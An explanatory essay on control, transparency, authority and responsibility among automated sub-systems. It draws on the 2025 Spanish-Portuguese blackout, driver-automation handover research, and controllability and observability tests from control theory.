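# Transparency, Control, Responsibility and Autonomy of Automated Sub-systems in Networked Systems

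## What do transparency, ability, control, responsibility and autonomy mean for an automated sub-system?

Aircraft, telephone networks, power grids and cloud services all depend on automated sub-systems, which are parts of a larger system that sense, decide or act on their own. Examples include an aircraft's autothrottle and the software that steers traffic between data centres. Many such parts, often with different owners, form a networked system when each changes the conditions under which the others work. Engineers, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers have written about who controls such systems and who answers for them, but they use the same few words in different senses. A power grid is a useful example for defining these words because most of its sub-systems are simple, and because investigators have reconstructed the 2025 failure of one large grid almost second by second.

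### A grid and its parts

In a grid control room, a few operators watch voltages and power flows across a whole country, but they do little of the work by hand. Dispatch software sets the output of power stations, and voltage regulators on the large generators adjust them from moment to moment. Protection relays, which are essentially a sensor, a threshold and a switch, disconnect a plant or a line without human approval when the voltage or current passes a set limit.

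Voltage in an alternating-current grid depends largely on reactive power, the part of the power that flows back and forth without doing net work. Voltage rises when equipment supplies reactive power and falls when equipment absorbs it.

On 28 April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed because the voltage ran too high. It was the most severe blackout in Europe for over 20 years and the first of its kind, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary page by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators investigated. According to their account, which Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises, the system began to oscillate twice in the half hour before the collapse. Operators in Spain and France damped the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but this also raised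 the voltage.

From 12:32:00, voltages rose at many points of the Spanish network. Large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 MW and, as they did, absorbed less reactive power. At 12:32:57 a relay disconnected a transformer near Granada, which took 355 MW of generation off the grid. The grid lost another 727 MW at two substations near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW more in several regions within the next two seconds. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected, and more than 50 million people lost power.

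### Feedback loops, influence and control

*Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer et al., 2024) bases its vocabulary on the feedback loop, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener put at the centre of cybernetics in the 1940s. In a feedback loop, an agent, human or machine, perceives a situation, selects an action and acts, then perceives the result and uses it to steer the next action. Engineers call the loop closed when the result comes back to the agent and open when it does not.

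As far as voltage was concerned, Spain's wind and solar plants ran with the loop open. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel's own media briefing, sets out the reason. The plants operated at a fixed power factor, which holds reactive power Q in constant proportion to active power P:

Q = P · tan φ, with the angle φ fixed.

At a fixed power factor (cos φ) of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 20 Mvar of reactive power when producing 100 MW and about 10 Mvar when producing 50 MW, however high the voltage is. A plant in voltage control mode instead adjusts its reactive power Q roughly according to Q = Q₀ + K(V − V_ref), so it absorbs more as the voltage V rises above its target V_ref.

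Meanwhile, a much larger feedback loop had formed through the network, which nobody had designed. High voltage tripped a plant, which then stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and tripped the next plant. Each relay protected the equipment behind it by disconnecting, but together the relays pushed the voltage even higher.

According to Flemisch and colleagues, an agent controls a situation when it has enough influence for the situation to develop, or stay, as the agent prefers. Influence comes in degrees, and control begins beyond a threshold. By that standard, the operators controlled the oscillations at 12:22. Ten minutes later, they still had some influence on the voltage but no longer controlled it. Whether anyone could have had control is a question of controllability. Control theory has formal tests for controllability and for observability, which is whether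 an observer can work out a system's internal state from its inputs and outputs.

### Ability, authority, autonomy and responsibility

Ability means having the skill and resources, including time, to perceive, choose and act as a task requires. Authority is what an actor may do. It consists of control authority, which is permission to act, and change authority, which is permission to shift control to another actor, as when an operator switches a plant from automatic to manual running. A relay, for example, has control authority over one breaker but no change authority.

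Autonomy is how far an actor can and may act without depending on others. It doesn't require much intelligence. An overvoltage relay has one measurement and one threshold, yet it is almost wholly autonomous within its narrow job. Engineers grade the division of work between human and machine on scales of "levels of automation". Flemisch and colleagues treat a minimum of autonomy, like a minimum of ability, as a condition of control. If other forces affect a situation more than the agent does, the agent has at most influence, not control. They match ability and autonomy to two conditions that philosophers set for moral responsibility: knowing enough about what one is doing, and being free enough to do it.

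Before an event, responsibility is a duty that someone assigns to an actor, and afterwards it is the basis on which others judge how the actor behaved. An accountable actor must also explain the outcome and bear its consequences, so people and organisations are accountable even when a relay carried out the action.

Designers try to keep these properties in proportion, so that nobody has a duty without the means to fulfil it. In Spain, they had become mismatched in several ways at once.

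The wind and solar plants were able to help control voltage, but the rules did not allow it. They connect to the grid through inverters, power electronics that can adjust reactive power in response to voltage. After the blackout, three industry associations pointed out that the law had not let renewables take part in voltage control, as pv Europe reported. The associations had an interest in saying so, but the expert panel's findings support them. The plants kept to a fixed ratio under the Spanish rules of the time, and the panel considered the remedies technically feasible already. Spain revised the rule, known as Operational Procedure 7.4, on 12 June 2025. *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables* (Acosta, 2026) reports that the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had enabled 15 GW of renewables for voltage control by the end of October 2026, about 46% of the 32.5 GW that could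 provide it. Although a new rule can grant authority in a day, putting this one into practice has taken well over a year, and more than half the capacity is not yet enabled.

The control room operators, by contrast, were allowed to act but not able to, because they had too little time. They had full authority to connect the Spanish grid's shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some of the rest only minutes before, when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. They switched the reactors manually, so someone had to decide and work through the procedure, and only about 80 seconds passed between the first rise in voltage and Iberia falling out of step with the rest of Europe.

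Responsibility without control is harder to establish, because the parties dispute it. Red Eléctrica has to coordinate the restart of the power system after a blackout, but other companies own many of the stations needed to restart it. On the day of the blackout, several attempts to restart from local stations failed, including in Galicia and Andalusia, and renewable generation that nobody could control made it hard to keep the restored islands stable. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the regulator told Red Eléctrica to exercise greater control over the stations responsible for restoring supply, and warned that the restoration process had never been fully tested. This reprimand can be read to mean either that Red Eléctrica failed to use control it had, or that it was responsible for stations it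 could not fully control.

Rooftop solar is a clearer case. Overvoltage protection tripped enough systems of under 1 MW to add to the imbalance. Neither the transmission operator nor the local distributors could monitor or command most of these systems, but the transmission operator was still responsible for keeping the voltage within limits.

Blame for the blackout has fallen more on those who had the duty than on those who had control. The president of Aelec, the association of Spain's large electricity companies, holds Red Eléctrica responsible. In Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), she faults it for running the system that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation (conventional turbines turning in step with the grid) and for not correcting a known weakness in voltage control. The panel found that several large conventional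 generators had also fallen short of their reactive power requirements, and it expressly declined to assign liability to anyone.

### Visible to whom?

Transparency is how far a given person or machine can see what a sub-system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Most of the difficulty lies in specifying the person or machine, because at least four audiences need to see into a grid's sub-systems: the operator, the other sub-systems, the designer, and the investigator who examines a failure.

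An operator needs to know the system's present state and its near future early enough to act. The operator uses this information to form situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. Situation awareness depends on a mental model of what the other actors can do, may do and are doing. In April 2025, that model was missing the rooftop solar panels. The expert panel has also asked grid operators to make their reserves of reactive power visible in real time, because operators get no warning if they cannot see a reserve running down.

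Other sub-systems need information in a form their logic can use. An overvoltage relay near Badajoz responds to the voltage at its own terminals. It receives no message when a transformer near Granada disconnects, and can detect the loss only as a slight rise in that voltage, if at all. Showing both events on a control-room screen would not change how the relay trips. To change its behaviour, engineers would have to ensure that a usable signal reaches it within fractions of a second.

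The people who design the equipment and choose its settings need to know how it will behave in conditions that have not yet occurred. For that they need thresholds, time delays and models of the surrounding network, which they cannot get from live voltage readings. A wrong setting can remain in a relay for years without appearing on any screen. The panel found that some plants had overvoltage protection set to trip below the limits in the rules, and that some protection tripped immediately, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

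Finally, investigators rely on records. pv magazine reported that some of the parties in Spain could give no information on disconnections before the blackout, citing a lack of fault records. Because of such gaps, the panel could not establish the cause of some disconnections. It has since recommended a permanent framework for sharing data, so that the next investigation does not have to wait for ad hoc legal negotiations.

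The rooftop systems show that information useful to one audience may be of little use to another. Two inverter manufacturers had data showing that the small systems dropped out as the transmission voltage rose. The control rooms could not see this, and the panel obtained the data later, in aggregate, because the manufacturers volunteered it. Ownership of the data was one obstacle, but even with access, no operator could have read reports from thousands of inverters in 80 seconds, as an investigator with several months can. A single summary figure might have helped the operator, but it would have left out most of what the investigator wanted.

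### Control in the moment and control beforehand

So far control has meant what Flemisch and colleagues call direct control, where the feedback loop closes in the present, as when a driver watches the road and is ready to react at any time. They also describe indirect control, which people exercise in advance through design, rules and training. Indirect control is mainly feedforward, meaning that the response to an expected situation is fixed before the actual situation unfolds. Their example is military rules of engagement. An organisation writes the rules, trains soldiers in them or builds them into machines, and a court may later examine how they worked in practice.

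Much of what happened on 28 April was indirect control of this kind. Spanish rules let the 400 kV network run at up to 435 kV in transient conditions, while the harmonised range elsewhere in Europe is 380 to 420 kV. Other rules required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. The people who wrote these rules influenced that afternoon's voltage long beforehand, and together they left almost no gap between the highest voltage at which the grid could operate and the voltage at which plants could disconnect.

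Flemisch and colleagues concede that indirect control weakens as the interval between decision and outcome grows and the system becomes more complex. The earlier decision then determines less of the outcome, until most people would stop calling it control. They offer no measure of where that point lies, and there is probably no general one. For example, a relay threshold set 20 years ago still determines exactly when the relay trips, but the effect on the surrounding grid may have changed completely because other companies have since connected other plants.

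The panel recommends switching the shunt reactors automatically. In the terms above, this would give the reactors more autonomy and the operators less direct control over them, while the engineer who writes the switching rule would gain indirect control. The operators would then need to see what the automatic switch is about to do, and the engineer would need to see how the rule behaves when many reactors switch at once. Because several teams and organisations usually share in designing and owning such a system, *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* calls for joint design work and clear lines of responsibility among them.

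### Where the question came from

Research on automation developed around one person operating one machine, very often a pilot with an autopilot. Its guiding ideal was human-centred automation, in which the machine assists and the human stays in command and can therefore fairly be held responsible for the result. Networks make that ideal harder to uphold. In 2011 Gudela Grote of ETH Zürich and Johannes Weyer of TU Dortmund organised a workshop in the NeTWork series for academics from several disciplines and practitioners from several fields. The Foundation for an Industrial Safety Culture (FonCSI) provided most of the funding. *Control and accountability in highly-automated systems* (Marsden, 2011) summarised the discussion for decision-makers, emphasising accountability. *Beyond human-centred automation* (Grote, Weyer and Stanton, 2014) introduced the special issue of the journal *Ergonomics*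 that followed.

They were concerned that control and accountability were becoming separated, and they held that human-centred automation needed new modes of governance. In the Spanish case, for example, a better screen in the control room would have shown the operators more of the collapse, but it could not have changed the fixed power factor rule, corrected another company's relay settings or obliged a manufacturer to share its data. Firms and regulators have to settle such matters between them before a failure occurs.

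In the same issue, Hancock (2014), in *Automation*, asked whether people should automate a task at all, when the prevailing question was only whether they could. He suggested that automating every technical function without limit would eventually damage the quality of human life, and he looked for tasks, pursuits and pastimes to exempt. This is a fair question for flying or driving, but people are unlikely to value switching shunt reactors by hand for its own sake.

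## How should ability, authority, control and responsibility fit together?

In April 2025 Spain's grid operator had a duty that extended to rooftop panels it could not command, and its control room had authority over reactors it had no time to switch. Both mismatches break a consistency rule that Flemisch and colleagues use for humans and machines that share control. Some of them worked it out around 2012, for highly automated cars. For each actor it requires that

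responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability,

where all three are portions of the same task: the portion an actor has to answer for, the portion it may carry out, and the portion it can carry out.

An actor's authority should stay within its ability, because being permitted to do something doesn't give it the skill or time to do it, and an actor permitted to do more than it is able to do is likely to try. Ability includes resources, so a shift manager who has never switched a breaker can still hold authority over switching if competent staff are on duty. Responsibility should stay within authority, because it is unfair to blame people for not doing what the rules forbade. Responsibility should therefore also stay within ability.

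These inequalities set only upper limits. Spain's solar plants could have regulated voltage, but the rules didn't allow it, which wasted a useful ability without breaking either inequality. A designer could even satisfy the limit on responsibility by making nobody responsible for anything. The framework therefore adds that whoever has more control should carry more responsibility. If that is a machine, the people who built or run it carry its share. Ability can also create some pressure for more authority or responsibility. People who think highly of their own ability tend to want authority to match, and someone who could have rescued a stranger, and was free to, may be blamed for not trying.

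### The double bind

The link between responsibility and authority comes from research on accidents. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen, Cook and colleagues, 1994) describes "responsibility-authority double binds", in which people answer for an outcome but lack the authority to do what they think it needs. One case is a nuclear power plant studied by Hirschhorn. After the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission encouraged utilities to write detailed procedures, and this plant's managers told staff to follow every one word for word. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradictory. Staff were in the wrong if they departed from a bad procedure, and also if they followed it and the job failed. Licensed staff risked personal fines. To cope, staff developed a covert way of working, which one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said".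 Such workarounds keep a plant running but prevent its managers from seeing how the work is done.

Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, finds that people who work from procedures can fail either by sticking to a procedure that needed adapting or by adapting it badly.

An automated adviser can have the same effect. Early expert systems, programs that reason from stored knowledge to a diagnosis, asked the operator for data and then displayed a solution. The operator still formally made the decision, but according to *Behind Human Error*, the programs had in practice taken over the authority because they controlled how the problem was solved, and calling their output "advice" only disguised this. The operator could be judged wrong in hindsight for rejecting good advice, accepting bad advice, or rightly distrusting the advice but failing to find a better answer.

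Billings, who set out the principles of human-centred automation in aviation, concluded that people can remain responsible for safety only if they keep effective authority. This conclusion has less evidence behind it than its influence suggests. According to the book, the results are limited but consistently show that organisations that separate authority from responsibility cope worse with events they had not planned for.

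The consistency rule adds ability to the double bind described in Woods and Cook's *Nine Steps to Move Forward from Error* (2002) and by Dekker, because people can have full authority and still lack the means. ValuJet Flight 592 crashed after take-off from Miami when oxygen generators in its cargo hold caught fire, killing 110 people. Prosecutors charged employees of a maintenance contractor who had let the generators go on board without shipping caps. The mechanics had the authority to fit the caps, since the work card required it, but Dekker points out in *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?* that no caps were available in Miami. A mechanic without caps could still have refused to release the generators, but that would have taken a different kind of authority, and Dekker describes a workplace of bosses and sudden firings where few people would have felt they had it.

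Investigators also tend to overestimate what people were able to do. After an airliner crashed into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, its manufacturer listed the cockpit instruments that would have shown the crew they were in a left turn. Dekker (2002) objects in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* that data can be physically available but not observable to people who are busy with several other tasks. A display that nobody has time to read therefore adds nothing to the crew's ability, although it may make them look at fault in the accident report.

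### Drawing the shares

The framework's diagram for one human and one machine starts with a horizontal line. The human does all the controlling at the left end, the machine does it all at the right end, and they share it at every point between. H-Mode, a driving scheme modelled on a rider's use of the reins, has three points on this line. Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues (2019), in *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear*, put "tight rein" at about 80% driver and 20% automation, and "loose rein" at about 20% driver and 80% automation. In "secured rein" the automation does all the controlling.

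Two bars then show ability, the human's above the line and the machine's below it. Each bar covers the splits of control that the actor can handle. An alert driver on an empty road can handle all of them, so the upper bar runs the full length of the line. If the automation always needs the driver to contribute at least 20%, its bar stops at 80% machine control. In difficult conditions both bars may be short. If the driver can manage at most 40% and the automation at most 80%, they can only work together between 40/60 and 20/80.

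Within the workable range, the designer draws a small box for each split of control authority that the system permits. Each box represents a mode of operation, and most systems offer only a few. The active mode has a solid outline and the others have dashed outlines. Arrows show change authority. A solid arrow means that an actor may switch the system to another mode, and a dashed arrow means that the actor may only propose the switch. In ordinary driving, the human typically has solid arrows in both directions and the machine has a dashed one.

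Finally, two vertical lines mark what each actor is actually contributing, and they should meet at the same point. A letter C marks the split that is officially in force, such as the one shown on the dashboard, and a letter R marks how responsibility is divided between the operator and the people behind the machine. The C can be in a different position from the vertical lines, for example when a driver presses the button for automated driving and relaxes, assuming that this hands over control, but the automation is unable to accept it.

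### A worked example

Suppose ten switching operations must be finished within two minutes, but an operator can finish only four in that time. The company has authorised the operator to carry out all ten and will blame the operator if any are not done. The operator's ability is therefore 40%, while their authority and responsibility are both 100%.

Responsibility does not exceed authority here, so Billings's condition looks satisfied, and the company can truthfully say that the operator was free to act. But authority exceeds ability, and so does responsibility. The repairs differ in what they leave broken:

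| Repair | Ability | Authority | Responsibility | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 100% | 100% | Authority and responsibility exceed ability |
| Warn the operator two minutes earlier | 80% | 100% | 100% | The same, by a smaller margin |
| Cut authority | 40% | 40% | 100% | Responsibility exceeds authority and ability |
| Move responsibility | 40% | 100% | 40% | Authority exceeds ability |
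| Cut authority and move responsibility | 40% | 40% | 40% | Somebody else must cover the other 60% |

Raising ability is the only fix that lets the same person do more of the switching. Better visibility can help, but only if the operator was slow because they didn't see the problem. An earlier warning doubles the time available and therefore the number of operations. A clearer picture of the network that came no earlier would change little if the operator was already limited by how fast they could carry out the switching.

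Cutting authority alone makes things worse by putting the operator in a true double bind. Moving responsibility alone is fairer, but six operations still go undone, and the operator may take on work that should go to something faster. The last repair is sound if an automatic switch takes over the other six operations and the people who design and maintain it accept responsibility for them.

Even then, the percentages can mislead. If the operator can do operations one to four out of ten and the automation can do one to six, their abilities add up to 100%, but nobody can do the last four. The diagram's single line assumes that one actor can take over whatever the other gives up. The line also has no unit. In driving, 40% of control could mean two fifths of the steering force, of the time or of the decisions, and the shares in H-Mode are rough descriptions rather than measurements. Responsibility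 is even vaguer before an accident, although courts sometimes divide it in percentages afterwards. The rule therefore works best for comparisons that need no measurement, such as that a person who could finish only four operations should not be held responsible for ten.

### When each side misjudges the other

A well-designed split of ability, authority, control and responsibility can still fail if the actors have different models of which split is in force. The driver's mental model of the automation comes from the manual, the display and past experience. The automation's model of the driver can be as simple as a single software variable that records who is in control.

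Suppose the driver believes that the automation is supplying 80% of the control and so contributes 20%. The software assigns 80% to the driver, so the automation also contributes only 20%. The total is 40%, leaving a control deficit of 60%, and the car drifts although each is behaving correctly by its own model. In the opposite case, each contributes 80% as if it were in charge. The total is 160%, a control surplus, and they steer against each other.

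In a car the deficit is more dangerous, because a vehicle that nobody is steering may crash. A surplus mostly irritates the driver, and the automation can end it by giving way. This ranking probably depends on the driver feeling the automation's force through the wheel. If two controllers act on the same process from different places, they may counteract each other for a long time before anyone notices.

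Both errors come from poor transparency. A better dashboard solves only half of the problem, because the automation also needs to detect what the driver is doing.

### Handing over without a gap

Deficits are most likely during a handover, when one actor has given up control and the other has not yet taken it. HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated vehicles, addressed this with interlocked transitions, in which the actor that starts a handover keeps control until there is clear evidence that the other has taken over.

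When the automation approaches a stretch of road that its sensors cannot handle, it alerts the driver while it can still drive, and the display shifts its marker towards the driver. The automation withdraws only when it detects hands on the wheel and a deliberate input, such as force on the wheel or a pedal, or the press of a button for a lower level of automation. Responsibility passes to the driver at the same time. If the driver does not react, the alarms escalate. If the driver still does not react, the car carries out a minimum-risk manoeuvre, in which it stops safely and stays there until the driver takes over.

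HAVEit limited the automation's change authority to a few cases. The automation could start a handover to the driver when conditions exceeded its ability, or when it detected that the driver was drowsy or distracted. It could take more control in an emergency that required braking, or after the driver ignored escalating alarms. In all other cases it could only suggest a change. Drivers in the project's tests understood and accepted the handovers triggered by drowsiness or distraction.

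*Beyond Levels of Automation* (Flemisch, Herzberger and colleagues, 2024) treats the minimum-risk manoeuvre as a separate mode, because the car is as highly automated as before but is now dealing only with an emergency. The paper also warns that users can tell only a limited number of modes apart. Adding safeguards of this kind therefore carries some risk of confusing users.

The interlock has a weakness, which is that hands on a wheel prove contact and little else. Flemisch and colleagues note that moving hands and feet back to the controls accounts for only part of the delay when a driver takes over. Most of it is the time the driver needs to understand the traffic again. HAVEit's sensors could confirm the quick part of the handover, but they had no direct way to confirm the slow part. (Experiments on how long this takes, and whether displays shorten it, belong to a later section.)

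The minimum-risk manoeuvre also requires a safe state that the system can reach. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot. A power station can disconnect itself, but in Spain that was safe only for the disconnected plant, not for the rest of the grid.

### Who should have the last word?

HAVEit deliberately broke the consistency rule in one situation. When a collision was imminent and the driver could not react in time, the automation took full control. The driver could still take control back, despite having almost no ability to use it well then. The designers accepted this because the law at the time required that drivers could always override the car's interventions.

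Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that a machine should sometimes take authority without asking. They set this against the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. Their argument rests on two driving situations. In the first, the car ahead brakes hard and the driver does nothing. The computer can either sound a warning or apply the brakes itself. Given that the danger is real and the driver is not braking, the chances of avoiding an accident are:

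with a warning: P(danger detected) × P(inaction detected) × P(driver responds)

with automatic braking: P(danger detected) × P(inaction detected)

The two formulas differ only in the last factor. It cannot exceed 1, so automatic braking is never worse than a warning at preventing the accident, even when the computer is unreliable. In an invented example, the computer detects 95% of dangers and 98% of driver inaction, and drivers respond in time to 70% of warnings. Warnings then prevent about 65% of these accidents, and automatic braking prevents about 93%. The calculation assumes that the two kinds of detection fail independently and that the brakes work as intended.

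False alarms are equally likely with both designs, but they do not cost the same. An unnecessary warning is annoying and erodes trust, while unnecessary emergency braking may cause a collision from behind. Inagaki and Sheridan discuss these costs without weighing them against the accidents prevented. The weighing takes one more step. Consider the moments when a driver is not braking, and let p be the share of them that are dangerous. Let d be the chance of detecting a real danger, r the chance that the driver responds to a warning, and f the chance of a false detection. If an accident costs L, and a false emergency stop costs c more than a false warning, then automatic braking is better when

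p · d · (1 − r) · L > (1 − p) · f · c.

With d and r as above, and with p and f both at one in a thousand, automatic braking is worthwhile if an accident is more than about 3.5 times as bad as a false stop. If false detections are ten times as common, the accident has to be about 35 times as bad. The case for machine authority therefore depends heavily on how rarely the machine detects danger when there is none. Waiting longer before deciding would reduce false detections, and the delay is less of a problem for automatic braking than for a warning, since a late warning leaves the driver little time to respond.

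In the second situation, the driver starts to change lanes into the path of a faster car. The computer can warn the driver, stiffen the steering wheel so that the driver has to push harder (soft protection), or ignore the driver's steering for a while (hard protection). Hard protection prevents the most accidents, by the same reasoning as before. But if the computer has misread the traffic, hard protection blocks a safe lane change, while soft protection lets a determined driver go ahead.

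Inagaki had tested both situations with Itoh and Nagai in a driving simulator. Warnings prevented too few accidents because some drivers ignored them. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but had reservations about hard protection. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. The computer never made a mistake in these experiments, so drivers may well be less willing to accept a fallible one.

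For the last second before a collision, the consistency rule supports Inagaki and Sheridan's position. The driver's ability has fallen to almost nothing, so the driver's authority and blame for what happens in that second should fall too. The best argument for HAVEit's override is that the computer assessing the driver's ability relies on sensors that may be wrong. An override protects against that error, but it also allows some accidents when the computer is right and the driver interferes. Soft protection is a reasonable compromise, and Inagaki and Sheridan also favour combining the machine's power to take authority with the human's power to take it back.

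### Autonomy, accountability and more than two actors

Flemisch and colleagues extend the rule to autonomy and accountability in their 2024 bow-tie model, named after a diagram with a critical situation at the centre, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. They argue that people have meaningful human control (discussed in a later section) only if they have enough ability, authority and autonomy, and that others can hold them accountable only if they have this control. Autonomy covers a case that the original rule missed. An engineer at a Spanish power plant might have had all the necessary skills and permissions and still have been unable to hold the local voltage, because disconnections elsewhere moved it further than one plant could correct. Blaming people in such a position turns them into what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

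The extended model also ties ability to good situation awareness, a moderate workload and well-calibrated trust. Visibility can therefore improve an operator's ability and so justify giving them more authority, but it does not itself confer authority or reduce the neighbours' influence.

One of the chapter's examples is hard to reconcile with the rule. A driver who is too drunk to steer has almost no ability, yet most people would blame the driver for a crash, because the driver chose to drink knowing they would have to drive later. Responsibility therefore has to be compared with ability at the time of the decision that mattered, which may be long before the accident. The same reasoning applies to the company that left one operator with ten switches and two minutes.

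The single line also becomes too simple as the task grows. Flemisch and colleagues divide driving into layers, from choosing the route through choosing manoeuvres to moment-by-moment steering, and the split between driver and automation can differ at each layer. A driver might choose the route alone, share the choice of lane and leave the steering to the automation. Showing this would take three lines, one for each layer.

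Ability, authority, control and responsibility are harder to fit together when there are more actors. The bow-tie model surrounds the human and machine with larger systems, organisations and societies, but it was presented as a rough mind map and has no method for combining the shares of many actors. If every actor needs a correct belief about every other, two actors need two beliefs and n actors need n(n − 1), which is 90 for a network of ten. The number of interlocks grows in the same way, because each handover needs a known recipient that can confirm it. The Spanish plants that disconnected had no such recipient for their share of the reactive power.

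## What must be visible before a sub-system can be controlled?

Safe handovers depend on each sub-system detecting what the others are doing. A network contains a lot to detect, but a controller can ignore some of it without harm. For systems that linear equations describe well, control theory has exact tests for which parts a controller can infer from its sensors and which it can influence.

### State equations and rank tests

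Engineers describe such a system by its state x, a list of the quantities that determine what it does next, such as temperatures, speeds or voltages. Two equations cover how the system behaves and what a controller can see of it:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

y = Cx

The state's rate of change depends on the present state through the matrix A and on the controller's inputs u through the matrix B. The controller receives only the sensor readings y. The matrix C specifies which parts of the state the sensors measure.

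Around 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman worked out a test for controllability and another for observability. If the state consists of n quantities, the inputs can bring the system to any state when the matrix

[B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

has rank n, which means that its columns point in n independent directions. B contains the directions in which the inputs push the state directly. AB contains the directions in which that push spreads through the system's internal connections, and the later terms follow it further.

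The test for observability mirrors the test for controllability. The engineer stacks C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹, and checks that the resulting matrix has rank n. C describes what the sensors measure, and CA describes what an observer can learn from how fast the readings change.

### A sensor in the wrong place

Suppose that a chemical reactor heats itself faster the further it is above its target temperature, and that an electric heater warms it. Let x₁ be the heater's power above its normal setting, x₂ the reactor's temperature above target, and u the command to the heater. With time in minutes,

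dx₁/dt = −x₁ + u

dx₂/dt = x₁ + 0.5x₂

In matrix form, A = [[−1, 0], [1, 0.5]], where each inner bracket is a row, and B is the column [1, 0]. Then AB = [−1, 1], which is not a multiple of B, so the matrix with columns B and AB has rank 2 and the system is controllable. The command changes the heater's power, which changes the temperature.

If the only sensor is on the heater, then C = [1, 0] and CA = [−1, 0], which is C with the sign reversed. The observability matrix therefore has rank 1, and the reactor's temperature is unobservable. This is dangerous because the temperature is unstable, and an uncorrected error doubles about every 1.4 minutes.

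No controller that relies on this sensor can stabilise the reactor. The heater's power never depends on the temperature, so the sensor gives the same readings whether the reactor starts exactly on target or a hundredth of a degree above it. The controller therefore sends the same commands in both cases. If those commands keep the reactor on target in one case, then in the other it is 1.5 degrees off after ten minutes and would be more than 200 degrees off after twenty if the equations still held.

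Moving the sensor to the reactor solves the problem. With C = [0, 1], CA = [1, 0.5] and the rank is 2. The controller can calculate the heater's power without measuring it, because x₁ = dy/dt − 0.5y. Even the crude rule u = −y, which turns the heater down by as much as the reactor is too hot, now brings the temperature back to target in shrinking swings.

### Visible but out of reach

The opposite failure is also possible. Suppose the reactor has no heater but warms a storage tank downstream, and the only input and the only sensor are on the tank. If x₁ is now the reactor's temperature and x₂ is the tank's, then A = [[0.5, 0], [1, −1]], B = [0, 1]ᵀ and C = [0, 1].

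The observability matrix has rows C = [0, 1] and CA = [1, −1], so its rank is 2. An operator can therefore calculate the reactor's temperature from the tank's temperature, its rate of change and the cooling applied. But AB = [0, −1] = −B, so the controllability matrix has rank 1. Nothing the operator does to the tank affects the reactor, so the operator can track the reactor's temperature error as it doubles every 1.4 minutes but cannot correct it.

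The operator could still keep the tank at its target temperature for a while by cooling it harder and harder. The gauge would look steady while the reactor ran away, until the cooling reached its limit. Anyone who watched only the gauge, and not the cooling effort, would think the plant was under control.

Visibility and control are therefore separate requirements, and feedback needs both. Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) point out in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks* that control based on measurements cannot influence a state that is uncontrollable or unobservable. This matters less if the state settles by itself. If the reactor in the first example had lost heat instead of gaining it, the misplaced sensor would have been a nuisance rather than a hazard. At a minimum, a controller must be able to observe and influence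 every part of the system that would otherwise be unstable.

### From two parts to thousands

Kalman's tests need every number in A, B and C. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) notes that many of these numbers are unknown for a large network. Engineers may still know which parts affect which, and structural controllability uses only this information. If some choice of strengths for the existing connections makes the system controllable, almost every choice does.

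In 2011 Liu, Slotine and Barabási used this idea to count the driver nodes of a network, the smallest set of nodes that need inputs of their own. Their method finds a maximum matching, the largest set of links in which no two share a start node or an end node. A node needs its own input if no matched link ends at it. A network with N nodes and M matched links therefore has N − M driver nodes, or one if a matched link ends at every node.

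When a central controller sends the same command to four devices, all four links start at the controller. Only one of them can be in the matching, so the network needs 5 − 1 = 4 driver nodes. The controller alone is not enough because each device in this model adds up what it receives. The same command moves all four by the same amount, so the differences between them never change unless some devices get separate inputs.

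The number of driver nodes in real networks depended mainly on how many links the nodes had. *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017) reports that sparse networks with a few hubs needed the most inputs, and *Handbook of Network Analysis* (2014) reports that the driver nodes tended not to be the hubs. This suggested that many real networks would be very hard to control.

Cowan and his co-authors accepted the mathematics of Liu, Slotine and Barabási but rejected their modelling assumption that a node's state never changes unless something acts on it or the data include a link from the node to itself. Most real components drift back towards some resting value, as when a hot part cools or a charge leaks away, and this tendency works like a link from the node to itself. These links alone form a complete matching, so a single input is enough to control almost any network, as long as every node lies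 downstream of it.

In the example, the effect of old commands now fades at a different speed in each of the four devices, so a carefully varied command from the centre can set each device to a different value. Cowan and colleagues concede that the original assumption may be reasonable when a controller acts much faster than the nodes drift. They also regard their own answer, that one input is enough, as impractical, and take it as evidence that counting driver nodes is the wrong approach. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) gives another reason for doubt. When its model placed the changing quantities on the links instead of the nodes, gene-regulation networks became particularly easy to control, although they are among the hardest in the original model.

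### Control at a feasible effort

The single input fails in practice because it needs too much force. Suppose the levels of two devices decay at rates of 1 and 1.01 per minute, and the controller has to set them one unit apart. The devices respond almost identically to every command. The difference d between their levels changes at the rate −1.01d + 0.01x₁, where x₁ is the level of the first device. Only 1% of x₁ feeds the difference, so x₁ has to exceed 100 at some moment, however long the controller takes, and most equipment would break before reaching that level.

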